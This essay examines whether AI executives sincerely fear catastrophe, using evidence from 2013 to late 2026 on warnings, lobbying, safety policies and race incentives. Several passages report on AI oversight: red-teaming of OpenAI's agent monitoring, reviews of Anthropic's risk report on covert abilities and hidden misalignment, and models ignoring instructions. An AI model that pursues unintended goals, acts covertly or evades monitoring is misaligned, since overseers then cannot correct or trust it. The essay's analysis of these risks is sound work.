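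In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious car makers exist. A fire risk only makes a truck worse, but a warning about AI can also advertise its abilities. A model that can break into a bank is probably also good at ordinary programming, and Serazio similarly writes that a technology that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails.

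Warnings about AI's power make a better sales pitch than warnings about losing control of it, because a company buying an AI agent wants it to be capable but also to follow instructions. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which is unlikely to attract customers. We would expect warnings meant as marketing to resemble the commercial, which raised a similar fear but presented Anthropic as the company working on the answer.

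### Do warnings distract from present harms?

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as telling a conference in November 2025 that AI "is already killing us today". She meant that it puts people out of work, helps to spy on them, spreads falsehoods and gives a few companies too much power. AI companies have something to gain from talking about extinction if it distracts people from these problems.

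*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

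In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The larger third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance.

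These experiments measured what people thought after reading a few headlines, but Kayser-Bril's complaint is mostly about governments. He says that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement, praised voluntary rules seconds later, and within months was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. A legislature has limited time, so it could neglect present harms even if voters still cared about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

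But companies had lobbied against the Act for ordinary commercial reasons, and some governments worried about falling behind, so the order of events in Brussels doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the retreat. California is a counterexample. Swoboda and colleagues note that Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

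### Do warnings bring favourable rules?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that are meant to restrain it. Safety rules can help large companies when compliance costs every company the same amount. Suppose a law requires tests that cost every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the tests, while a startup with $100 million spends half of its revenue. If the law exempts small developers, however, only the large company pays. Whether a safety law favours large companies therefore depends on how legislators write its provisions, which general warnings about extinction don't specify.

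SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, focused on the largest models. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* A company that wanted rules to hold back its smaller competitors would also oppose a bill aimed at itself, so their opposition doesn't prove that they aren't seeking regulation for their own benefit, though it is sometimes cited as proof. But it does show that frightening legislators is a risky way to get favourable rules, since the legislators may write unfavourable ones.

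Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* makes a different accusation, that doomsday stories scare lawmakers into passing laws that free companies from oversight. A company could avoid oversight this way by proposing a weak law when the public demands a strong one.

Some reporting from October 2026 fits that worry. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They thought Congress couldn't pass anything yet, but were racing to educate its members to influence the rules it would turn to after a catastrophe. OpenAI said that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and that it considered none of them inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

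If the report is right, the executives were trying to protect their companies because they took the risk of a disaster seriously. An executive who thought the danger was invented would have little reason to prepare for it in private. However, they were planning for a disaster that would leave Congress functioning, so the report is little evidence of whether they fear extinction.

### What sincerity and strategy predict

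Executives surely know that warnings can help their companies, so the fourth premise is mostly true. It doesn't follow that they are lying, any more than it does for the roofer. To find out whether the executives are lying, we need observations that would be likely if they believed the warnings and unlikely if they didn't, or the reverse.

If executives are faking their alarm, they should be calmer when no customer, investor or politician is listening, competitors who care mainly about sales should give the same warnings, and the warnings should stop once they cost more than they bring in. If the fear is real, executives should also express it in private and keep doing so when it costs them some money, and competitors who don't share it should sound calm.

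#### Calmer in private?

The founders' old emails mostly support the view that their warnings are sincere. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites further evidence, a 62-page record of a debate about AI safety strategy in October 2013. Amodei took part in the debate before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in the technology industry. This is very strong evidence that he didn't invent the concern to sell Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence of how worried he is now, because 13 years and a great fortune could have changed his mind.

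Alexander also includes an anecdote that fits the marketing theory better, though he tells it for another reason. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that he gave executives a presentation on how AI labs might avert a catastrophic arms race, and that Greg Brockman kept coming back to how to raise more money and win. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Elon Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. He apparently sounded more frightened to the donor than to his colleagues, as we would expect if the warnings were a sales pitch. But Hedley's account is one person's recollection from years later, and Brockman may have thought that winning was the way to prevent the disaster.

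Testimony from staff suggests that the fear is real. Coxon said he heard more of it in private than in public. Lovely quotes an employee of a leading AI company who had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings" and found that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". The employee wrote this about a year before Lovely's December 2024 article, so Coxon's later posts can't have influenced it. Neither witness named anyone, and employees may prefer to think well of their bosses. Still, staff who knew from private conversations that the fear was feigned would be unlikely to describe it this way.

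#### Do competitors warn too?

Lovely mainly argues that if fear of extinction were good for technology companies, their leaders would be spreading it. When he wrote, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were in technology, and Musk was the only current leader of a big technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. The others mostly said the benefits would far outweigh the dangers.

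Huang has since become more emphatic. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at 0%. He also wanted governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). By late October he was calling the warnings "cheap" (*Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

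This is fairly good evidence against the idea that fear helps sell AI in general, but weak evidence against the idea that it helps sell Anthropic's AI in particular. Nvidia sells chips to almost every AI developer and would lose orders if they all slowed down. Anthropic sells models to companies that could buy similar ones elsewhere, and it benefits if those customers think AI is dangerous and Anthropic is careful. A clever marketing department at either company might well choose the message that company already gives.

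#### Do warnings stop when they become expensive?

By August 2026 the AI industry was unpopular. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Altman realising how much people disliked him, and *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes executives who thought some feel-good messaging would fix the problem. The marketing theory predicts this, although much of the anger was about data centres, which a warning about extinction wouldn't have addressed.

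In September the warnings became much stronger, and they put Anthropic's share offering at risk of delay, because the presidential adviser David Sacks and New York City's comptroller both wanted the company to postpone it. Amodei still called for a slowdown and repeated his warnings at the United Nations. If the company had cared only about the offering, it would probably have asked him to avoid the subject.

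But by then, tens of millions of people had read Coxon's posts, and Hubinger had confirmed in public that Anthropic's staff feared extinction. If Amodei had denied it, he would have contradicted his own head of alignment science, so agreeing may have been his least damaging option. The offering also went ahead in November, so the warnings did Anthropic less harm than its lawyers may have feared.

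Some of the alarm faded. In early October, Altman told Politico that AI's benefits justified accepting some harm (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). In November, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Both men may have been giving their honest opinion to people who were already frightened enough, or they may have noticed that fear was starting to hurt their business.

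| Observation | If the alarm is an act | If the fear is real | How well it separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei discussed the danger in 2013 | Very unlikely | Likely | Very well for his views then, less well for his views now |
| Staff report that executives express fear in private | Unlikely | Likely | Moderately well |
| Brockman reportedly asked colleagues how to win | Likely | Fairly likely | Poorly, and slightly favours an act |
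| Leaders of the largest technology companies reassure the public | Unlikely if fear sells all AI; likely if it sells only some companies' AI | Likely if those leaders don't share it | Moderately well against the general theory, poorly against the narrower one |
| Warnings continued through September 2026 | Fairly unlikely | Likely | Poorly, because denial was also expensive |
| Altman and Amodei later sounded calmer | Likely | Fairly likely | Poorly |

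Alexander concludes that all the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false". He is right to reject the claim that the companies' founders made up a danger they had never believed in. But he gives little evidence about whether the warnings are profitable, and an executive who has believed in the danger since 2013 can still choose when to mention it.

### Partly sincere

Most plausible explanations lie between pure marketing and disinterested honesty. One is that the fear is real but self-interest has shaped what executives conclude from it. Amodei has reasons to believe both that AI is dangerous and that the world is safer if careful companies such as his stay at the front. Wishful thinking is more likely in the second belief, because it justifies Anthropic's efforts to grow, whereas the belief in danger is of doubtful commercial value. Seymour similarly says that the risk is the justification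 for building the technology.

Another possibility is that the companies' culture magnifies the fear. Someone who joins an AI company because she is worried, and works with people who joined for the same reason, may become more worried without learning anything new. Her fear would then be sincere but a poor guide to the danger. Marcus (2026) takes a similar view in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He accepts that people at the companies mean what they say, but thinks they know little about the world beyond their technical work. He also thinks that a decade of such talk has mainly made the companies richer.

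Culture can't explain all of the fear, because many people outside the companies share it. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Researchers who worry may have been more likely to reply, but people outside Anthropic evidently believe in a 10% risk too. The companies' culture better explains the urgency, since Hubinger expects at least that much risk within ten years.

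Altman may be the best example of someone who is really worried but says so mainly when it suits him. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, he said publicly that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He sounded much calmer as OpenAI grew, then took the danger seriously again in September 2026, when almost everyone was talking about it. His views may also have changed as he saw how the models behaved, a possibility Lovely allows for.

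### Do executives understate the danger?

Coxon accused executives of the opposite, being more frightened than they admit. This would be the more ordinary kind of corporate dishonesty, since tobacco and nuclear companies played down the dangers of their products. Lovely lists the pressures on a growing AI company, including investors, lawyers and regulators. These all give executives a reason to sound reassuring, and Lovely thinks fear of regulation may be the strongest.

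Huang's confidence is good for Nvidia's sales, but that doesn't show that he expresses it for that reason or that he privately puts the chance of disaster above 0%. Critics who dismiss Amodei's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should, to be consistent, give Huang's reassurances no more weight. The same goes for Messer, who promises "the most magical age in human history" instead of extinction.

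The evidence of understatement is a little better for the companies that do issue warnings. Both Coxon and Lovely's anonymous employee described private fear, though only Coxon said it was greater than the fear executives show in public. Amodei said the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long. None of this shows how much any particular executive is holding back.

Both accusations can also be true of the same company at once. A company selling AI has reason to exaggerate what its models can do and to play down how poorly it can control them. It might warn that AI will soon be able to run a laboratory or take over a computer network, which makes the product sound impressive, but say much less about how often its own models ignore instructions.

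## Whether the concern changes what AI companies do

An AI executive can be sincerely frightened and still run the company much as a fearless one would. Three tests help to show whether fear of catastrophe influenced a particular decision:

1. The choice cost the company money, time or power that it could have kept.
2. Ordinary commercial reasons would not have led to the same choice.
3. Something written or said at the time ties the choice to catastrophic risk.

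A decision can pass one test for reasons unrelated to fear, since a failed product costs money and any press release can mention safety. Passing all three tests is good evidence that concern influenced the decision, but failing them is weaker evidence that the company is indifferent. A company that spent $500 billion on computing might have spent $600 billion if nobody there had been worried, and outsiders would not know.

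### From the September calls to December

Slowing down would be expensive for an AI company, so the calls for a slowdown in September 2026 are a natural place to look for signs that concern about risk affects what companies do. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

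Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. He made the second depend on the rest of the industry, and on governments because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break American antitrust law. The third step is up to governments.

Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all posted that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. None is known to have offered to slow down alone. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called their agreement a rare moment for the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

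The calls also didn't specify what would trigger a slowdown. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett) had earlier proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and all pause when one model fails, so each company knows in advance what would make it stop. In September the leaders agreed that the pace should be slower, but not on how much slower, when to start, or who would decide.

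On 29 September the heads of several AI companies met President Trump at the White House and signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the signatories. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. The accord left open whether these steps would later become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*.

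None of those promises limits how fast anyone may improve a model. Huang, who thinks there is no danger, could sign the same text as Amodei, which suggests that it required little of either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei said after the meeting that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

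Anthropic did carry out its own first step. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese-language Nihon Jiji Shimbun that from 15 October, six people from the evaluator METR had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. They also got company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns by trial and error) when two outside researchers began testing how it watched its own AI agents. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

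By early December, there was no public agreement between the companies to limit their pace. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. That is close to what Amodei's second step needs, but most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

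### Releases and spending

Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's essay. The same month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

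These releases fail all three tests for influence. They are what a company would do to make money, and nobody has published a record of fear delaying them. But a slowdown that began in September might not be visible by November, since companies start work on models long before they release them. Amodei had also warned that progress would "still seem fast" under his plan, so a reader who sees a new model every two months can't tell whether a company is pacing itself.

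Spending is slightly more informative, because it shows what a company expects to do. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure (Fortune, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A few days earlier, Mowshowitz had put the computing part at roughly $800 billion and thought the company would need more. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic would take about 13 years to bring in $895 billion.

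A company planning to stop would not sign such contracts, but one planning to slow down might, because it can use the same chips to serve customers or to study how its models behave. The total also doesn't show when Anthropic signed each contract, so some of it may date from before Amodei changed his mind. More importantly, the contracts make it harder for Anthropic to act on the fear later, whatever it intends now. A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars needs its revenue to keep growing, so a pause that would have been expensive in 2024 could bankrupt it in 2028.

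### Safeguards and restricted releases

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

This passes the record test easily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, ties such protections to models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. This also passes the cost test, at least modestly. Safeguards take work to build and sometimes block legitimate customers, and some people who can't get Mythos would have paid for it.

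It is harder to show that Anthropic's safeguards go beyond what its commercial interests require. If a customer used Claude to attack a hospital, Anthropic would face lawsuits, angry regulators and nervous buyers, so a company that cared only about money would also restrict the model, though perhaps less. Such a company might gamble that a biological attack won't happen, because those attacks are rare, but computer crime happens every day and would bring complaints at once. The biology safeguards are therefore somewhat better evidence of concern than the cybersecurity ones. Both mainly address people misusing AI and would do little about a model that nobody controls.

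### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its policy for AI speeding up AI research. The threshold is met if the company has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

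Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress in one year, measured at a baseline rate. The baseline is the fastest progress it has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power and gets three times as much out of each unit. That is a 9-fold gain (3 × 3). Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a company progressing at double the rate would make in one.

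*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's statements changed. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the document that accompanied Mythos 5.2, it wrote that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Both statements can be true, since the first is about one model and the second is about where the company is heading.

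Outside evaluators had already thought Anthropic was close to the line. In August the company reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version and, according to Zinner, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it was plausible that the company had crossed the line by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

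#### What the threshold triggers

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development work that AI searches for problems, and systematic checks on whether its models have developed bad tendencies. Anthropic also plans to become better at breaking its own safeguards than the outside testers it pays, and to publish its findings with at least one independent reviewer involved. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

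The policy recommends a much higher standard for the whole industry. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including a hostile state or its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic says of such recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

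*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic's earlier policy listed the protections required at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that promised less. The company explained that if one developer paused and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic had never paused under its commitment to do so unilaterally, and it withdrew that commitment nine months before announcing that it had met the threshold.

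Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if it has, or will soon have, a model that meets the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that case. It will then delay until it matches them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" pausing. Clear evidence of either condition would be very hard to get in a close race with secretive competitors.

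The November statement passes the record test, since Anthropic wrote the policy for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't clearly pass the other two. Leaving a known fact out of the filing could have led to a lawsuit, and telling investors nine days before the shares began trading that progress was doubling might have made them keener to buy. What Anthropic gives up depends on what it does next. If the logs and security projects take engineers and chips away from building better models, the threshold will have changed what the company does.

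### Whether safeguards or weakness kept the risk low

Anthropic concluded in its August Risk Report that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

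An AI model's limited capability can prevent harm even where other safeguards are missing, but it is the one protection that Anthropic's own success will remove. METR estimates that the company's models are now improving twice as fast as before.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch much of what remained. Anthropic lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. METR's reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples that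 Anthropic left out of the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the access that METR staff received later, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. It did neither, which put it at a small but real disadvantage because the findings were unwelcome and came out six days before the company published its share filing.

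Anthropic was less open in November, when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for assessing how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions would be consistent with either fear of a race or a wish to protect trade secrets.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

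Anthropic also has a body meant to restrain it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock. When Anthropic published its first safety policy in 2023, it described the Trust in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* as an attempt to adapt its governance to the "unique challenges and long-term opportunities" of AI that could transform society.

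Setting it up probably passes all three tests. The founders gave away the power to choose most of the board, which founders usually fight to keep, and their stated reason included AI's dangers. A reputation for responsibility helps with recruitment and sales, but a company could get most of that benefit from an advisory panel with no power.

There appears to be no public record of the Trust stopping or delaying a release. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic defends going ahead mainly on the grounds that competitors pose the same danger anyway. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and one other officer decide, and the Trust learns of the decision afterwards.

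The 2026 share offering also showed how much power the founders kept. A single share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the Trust's board seats, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The founders could use their votes to resist either shareholders who want Anthropic to take more risks or trustees who want it to take fewer.

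### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

In June 2026 Amodei called for strong regulation in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. According to the summary *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026), models above a certain amount of computing power would have to pass third-party tests for dangers including biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block unsafe releases.

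On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have required no licence for evaluators, let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

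The public and private versions differ most when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, which is likely to be true in most of the serious cases. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft that may be unsafe until the maker shows that it is safe. Under the leaked bill, a company could release a model that may be dangerous unless the government proved that a catastrophe was imminent, which is hard to prove even when it is true.

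Anthropic's private request was milder than the one it made in public at nearly the same time, a comparison that is rarely possible. The company may have thought that a weak law could pass and a strong one couldn't, or it may have expected Congress to toughen the draft. The bill would still have given the government a power it lacked. But a company that cared only about its own convenience would also want a law that is hard to use and replaces stricter state rules, so the bill is poor evidence that fear shaped Anthropic's lobbying.

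### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI also fired three safety researchers that month, in the disputed case described earlier.

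Robinson's resignation passes the tests better than most decisions in this section, but it was Robinson's decision, not OpenAI's. Robinson presumably gave up a well-paid job, money doesn't explain the choice, and Robinson gave a reason. The resignation shows that concern can change what an employee does. As evidence about OpenAI, it is testimony from someone who had an unusually good view of how the company described its own safety but who left unhappy. OpenAI says it slows down when needed, which would be strong evidence on the other side if the company named an occasion and said what it lost by delaying.

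The table applies the tests to all the cases.

| Case | What it cost the company | Would commerce alone explain it? | Record linking it to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Some secrecy and some unwelcome findings | Partly, since it helps Anthropic's reputation | Yes, Amodei's essay |
| Restricted access to Mythos 5.2 | Some sales | Largely | Yes, the safety policy |
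| Anthropic's threshold statement | Little so far | Possibly, given the law on filings | Yes, the safety policy |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders' power to choose most of the board | Probably not | Yes, in general terms |
| White House accord | Little | Largely | Weak |
| Bill circulated in Congress | Some new oversight, if it passed | Possibly | Amodei's essay, which asked for more |
| Releases after September | Nothing | Yes | None for their timing |
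| $895 billion of commitments | A great deal, as an investment | Yes | None known |
| Robinson's resignation | The loss of a senior employee | No, but it was not the company's choice | Criticism of OpenAI's culture |

Anthropic could take the measures that pass, or come close, without falling behind OpenAI. It admitted evaluators, restricted a model and gave trustees a say over its board. No case in the table shows a company letting a competitor get ahead because it was afraid of what it was building. The best-known example of a company doing so is older, from 2022, when Anthropic had a first version of Claude ready and held it back, citing safety and the fear of setting off a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and took the lead in the market. Anthropic was much smaller at the time and had not yet committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing.

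### How a worried company can still race

A company can fear catastrophe, prefer that everyone stopped, and still decide to continue. Suppose several companies are racing and the following invented numbers are common knowledge among them. The chance of catastrophe is 21% if they all race, 20% if one stops and 5% if they all stop. Each company would lose 100 units of whatever it cares about in a catastrophe, and would gain 5 units by racing.

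| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from catastrophe | Gain from taking part | Total for one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies race | 21% | 21 | 5 | −16 |
| This company stops alone | 20% | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| All companies stop | 5% | 5 | 0 | −5 |

If the company stops alone, it gives up 5 and reduces its expected loss by 1, so it ends up worse off by 4. If all the companies stop, each gives up 5 but reduces its expected loss by 16, so it ends up better off by 11. Each company would therefore sign an agreement to stop but would not stop without one. This means a company's executives could be sincere both in calling for a slowdown and in approving a larger training run.

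An agreement to stop might not last, either. Once everyone has stopped, a company that secretly restarts gains 5. If restarting would raise the chance of catastrophe from 5% to only 8%, the company loses 3 from the added risk and still comes out ahead, as would the next company to restart. Outside evaluators therefore matter even though they don't slow anyone down by themselves, because without them no company could trust the others to keep the agreement.

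### Does one company's exit matter so little?

The conclusion depends on the assumption that stopping alone would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, to 20%. With the other numbers unchanged, stopping alone becomes worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than five points, to below 16%.

A leading company's exit could do that if others followed. Suppose there is a probability *q* that they all do, and that otherwise none does. The expected loss from stopping is then 20 × (1 − *q*) + 5 × *q*. The loss from racing is 16, so stopping is better if *q* is above about 27%. A probability that high seems optimistic for companies whose owners have invested hundreds of billions of dollars. But one little-known researcher's resignation helped push three chief executives into calling for a slowdown, and if Anthropic stopped, governments would find the warning much harder to dismiss.

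Leaving could also make catastrophe more likely. Anthropic argues in its policy that the remaining developers would be the careless ones. If so, the chance of catastrophe might rise to 22% when Anthropic left, and it would have no reason to stop alone even if it gained nothing else by taking part.

The units also matter. If the 100 is what an executive could personally lose, a gain of 5 is easy to imagine, since people accept some risk to their lives for money and status. But if the 100 stands for the deaths of eight billion people, a gain of 5 would have to be worth 400 million lives, and no company's profits are worth that. An executive who counts everybody's lives and thinks that leaving would lower the risk by one percentage point ought to leave, because her company's success isn't worth 80 million expected deaths.

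So an executive who claims to act for humanity can't use the numbers in the table to justify racing. She has to believe that her exit wouldn't reduce the risk at all, or that taking part does an enormous amount of good. Amodei often talks about the good AI could do. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But if other companies would build the same dangerous systems without Anthropic, they would presumably find most of the same cures too, so Anthropic couldn't take credit for most of the benefits.

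The remaining argument for Anthropic's participation is that it is more careful than its replacement would be, or that it pushes others to be more careful. Amodei calls this a "race to the top".

### Is the belief in the race self-serving?

That claim is convenient for the people who make it, because it lets them do interesting work, become rich and feel responsible. OpenAI's founders made a similar claim about Google in 2015. Musk said he was attacking OpenAI because the fate of civilisation was at stake, and weeks later he founded a competitor. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong. Each company founded to make the race safer has also added a competitor to it.

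Anthropic's belief is convenient, but it can still be true, since its competitors would not vanish if it closed. One way to check how far self-interest explains the belief is to look for times when it led Anthropic to do something inconvenient. Holding back Claude in 2022 was inconvenient, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do now that it has far more to lose. The promise to delay if it had a clear lead would be a more recent example, but Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had one, and the policy leaves doubtful cases to its "best judgment". Stronger evidence would be a published estimate from Anthropic of how far behind its competitors are and how long it could therefore delay, though this would also give those competitors useful information.

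China makes the belief more plausible, but it doesn't explain all of the racing. Amodei fears that the Chinese Communist Party will develop more advanced AI than the United States. The forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises this part of his case, and notes that the dangers he describes include swarms of armed drones and a "global totalitarian dictatorship". Fear of China is a reason for American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, but not for Anthropic to stay ahead of OpenAI. The American companies could still slow down together by as much as their lead permits. Amodei's second step asks for roughly this, so his plan is consistent with his fear of China. Anthropic's behaviour since September is also consistent with that fear, but it is consistent with not wanting to lose customers as well.

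### Whether worried employees should leave

Employees face a smaller version of the same choice. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, told them to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Umoh had described the dilemma a few weeks earlier using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" and "voice". Employees who leave can speak freely, but they lose the access and influence they had inside the company.

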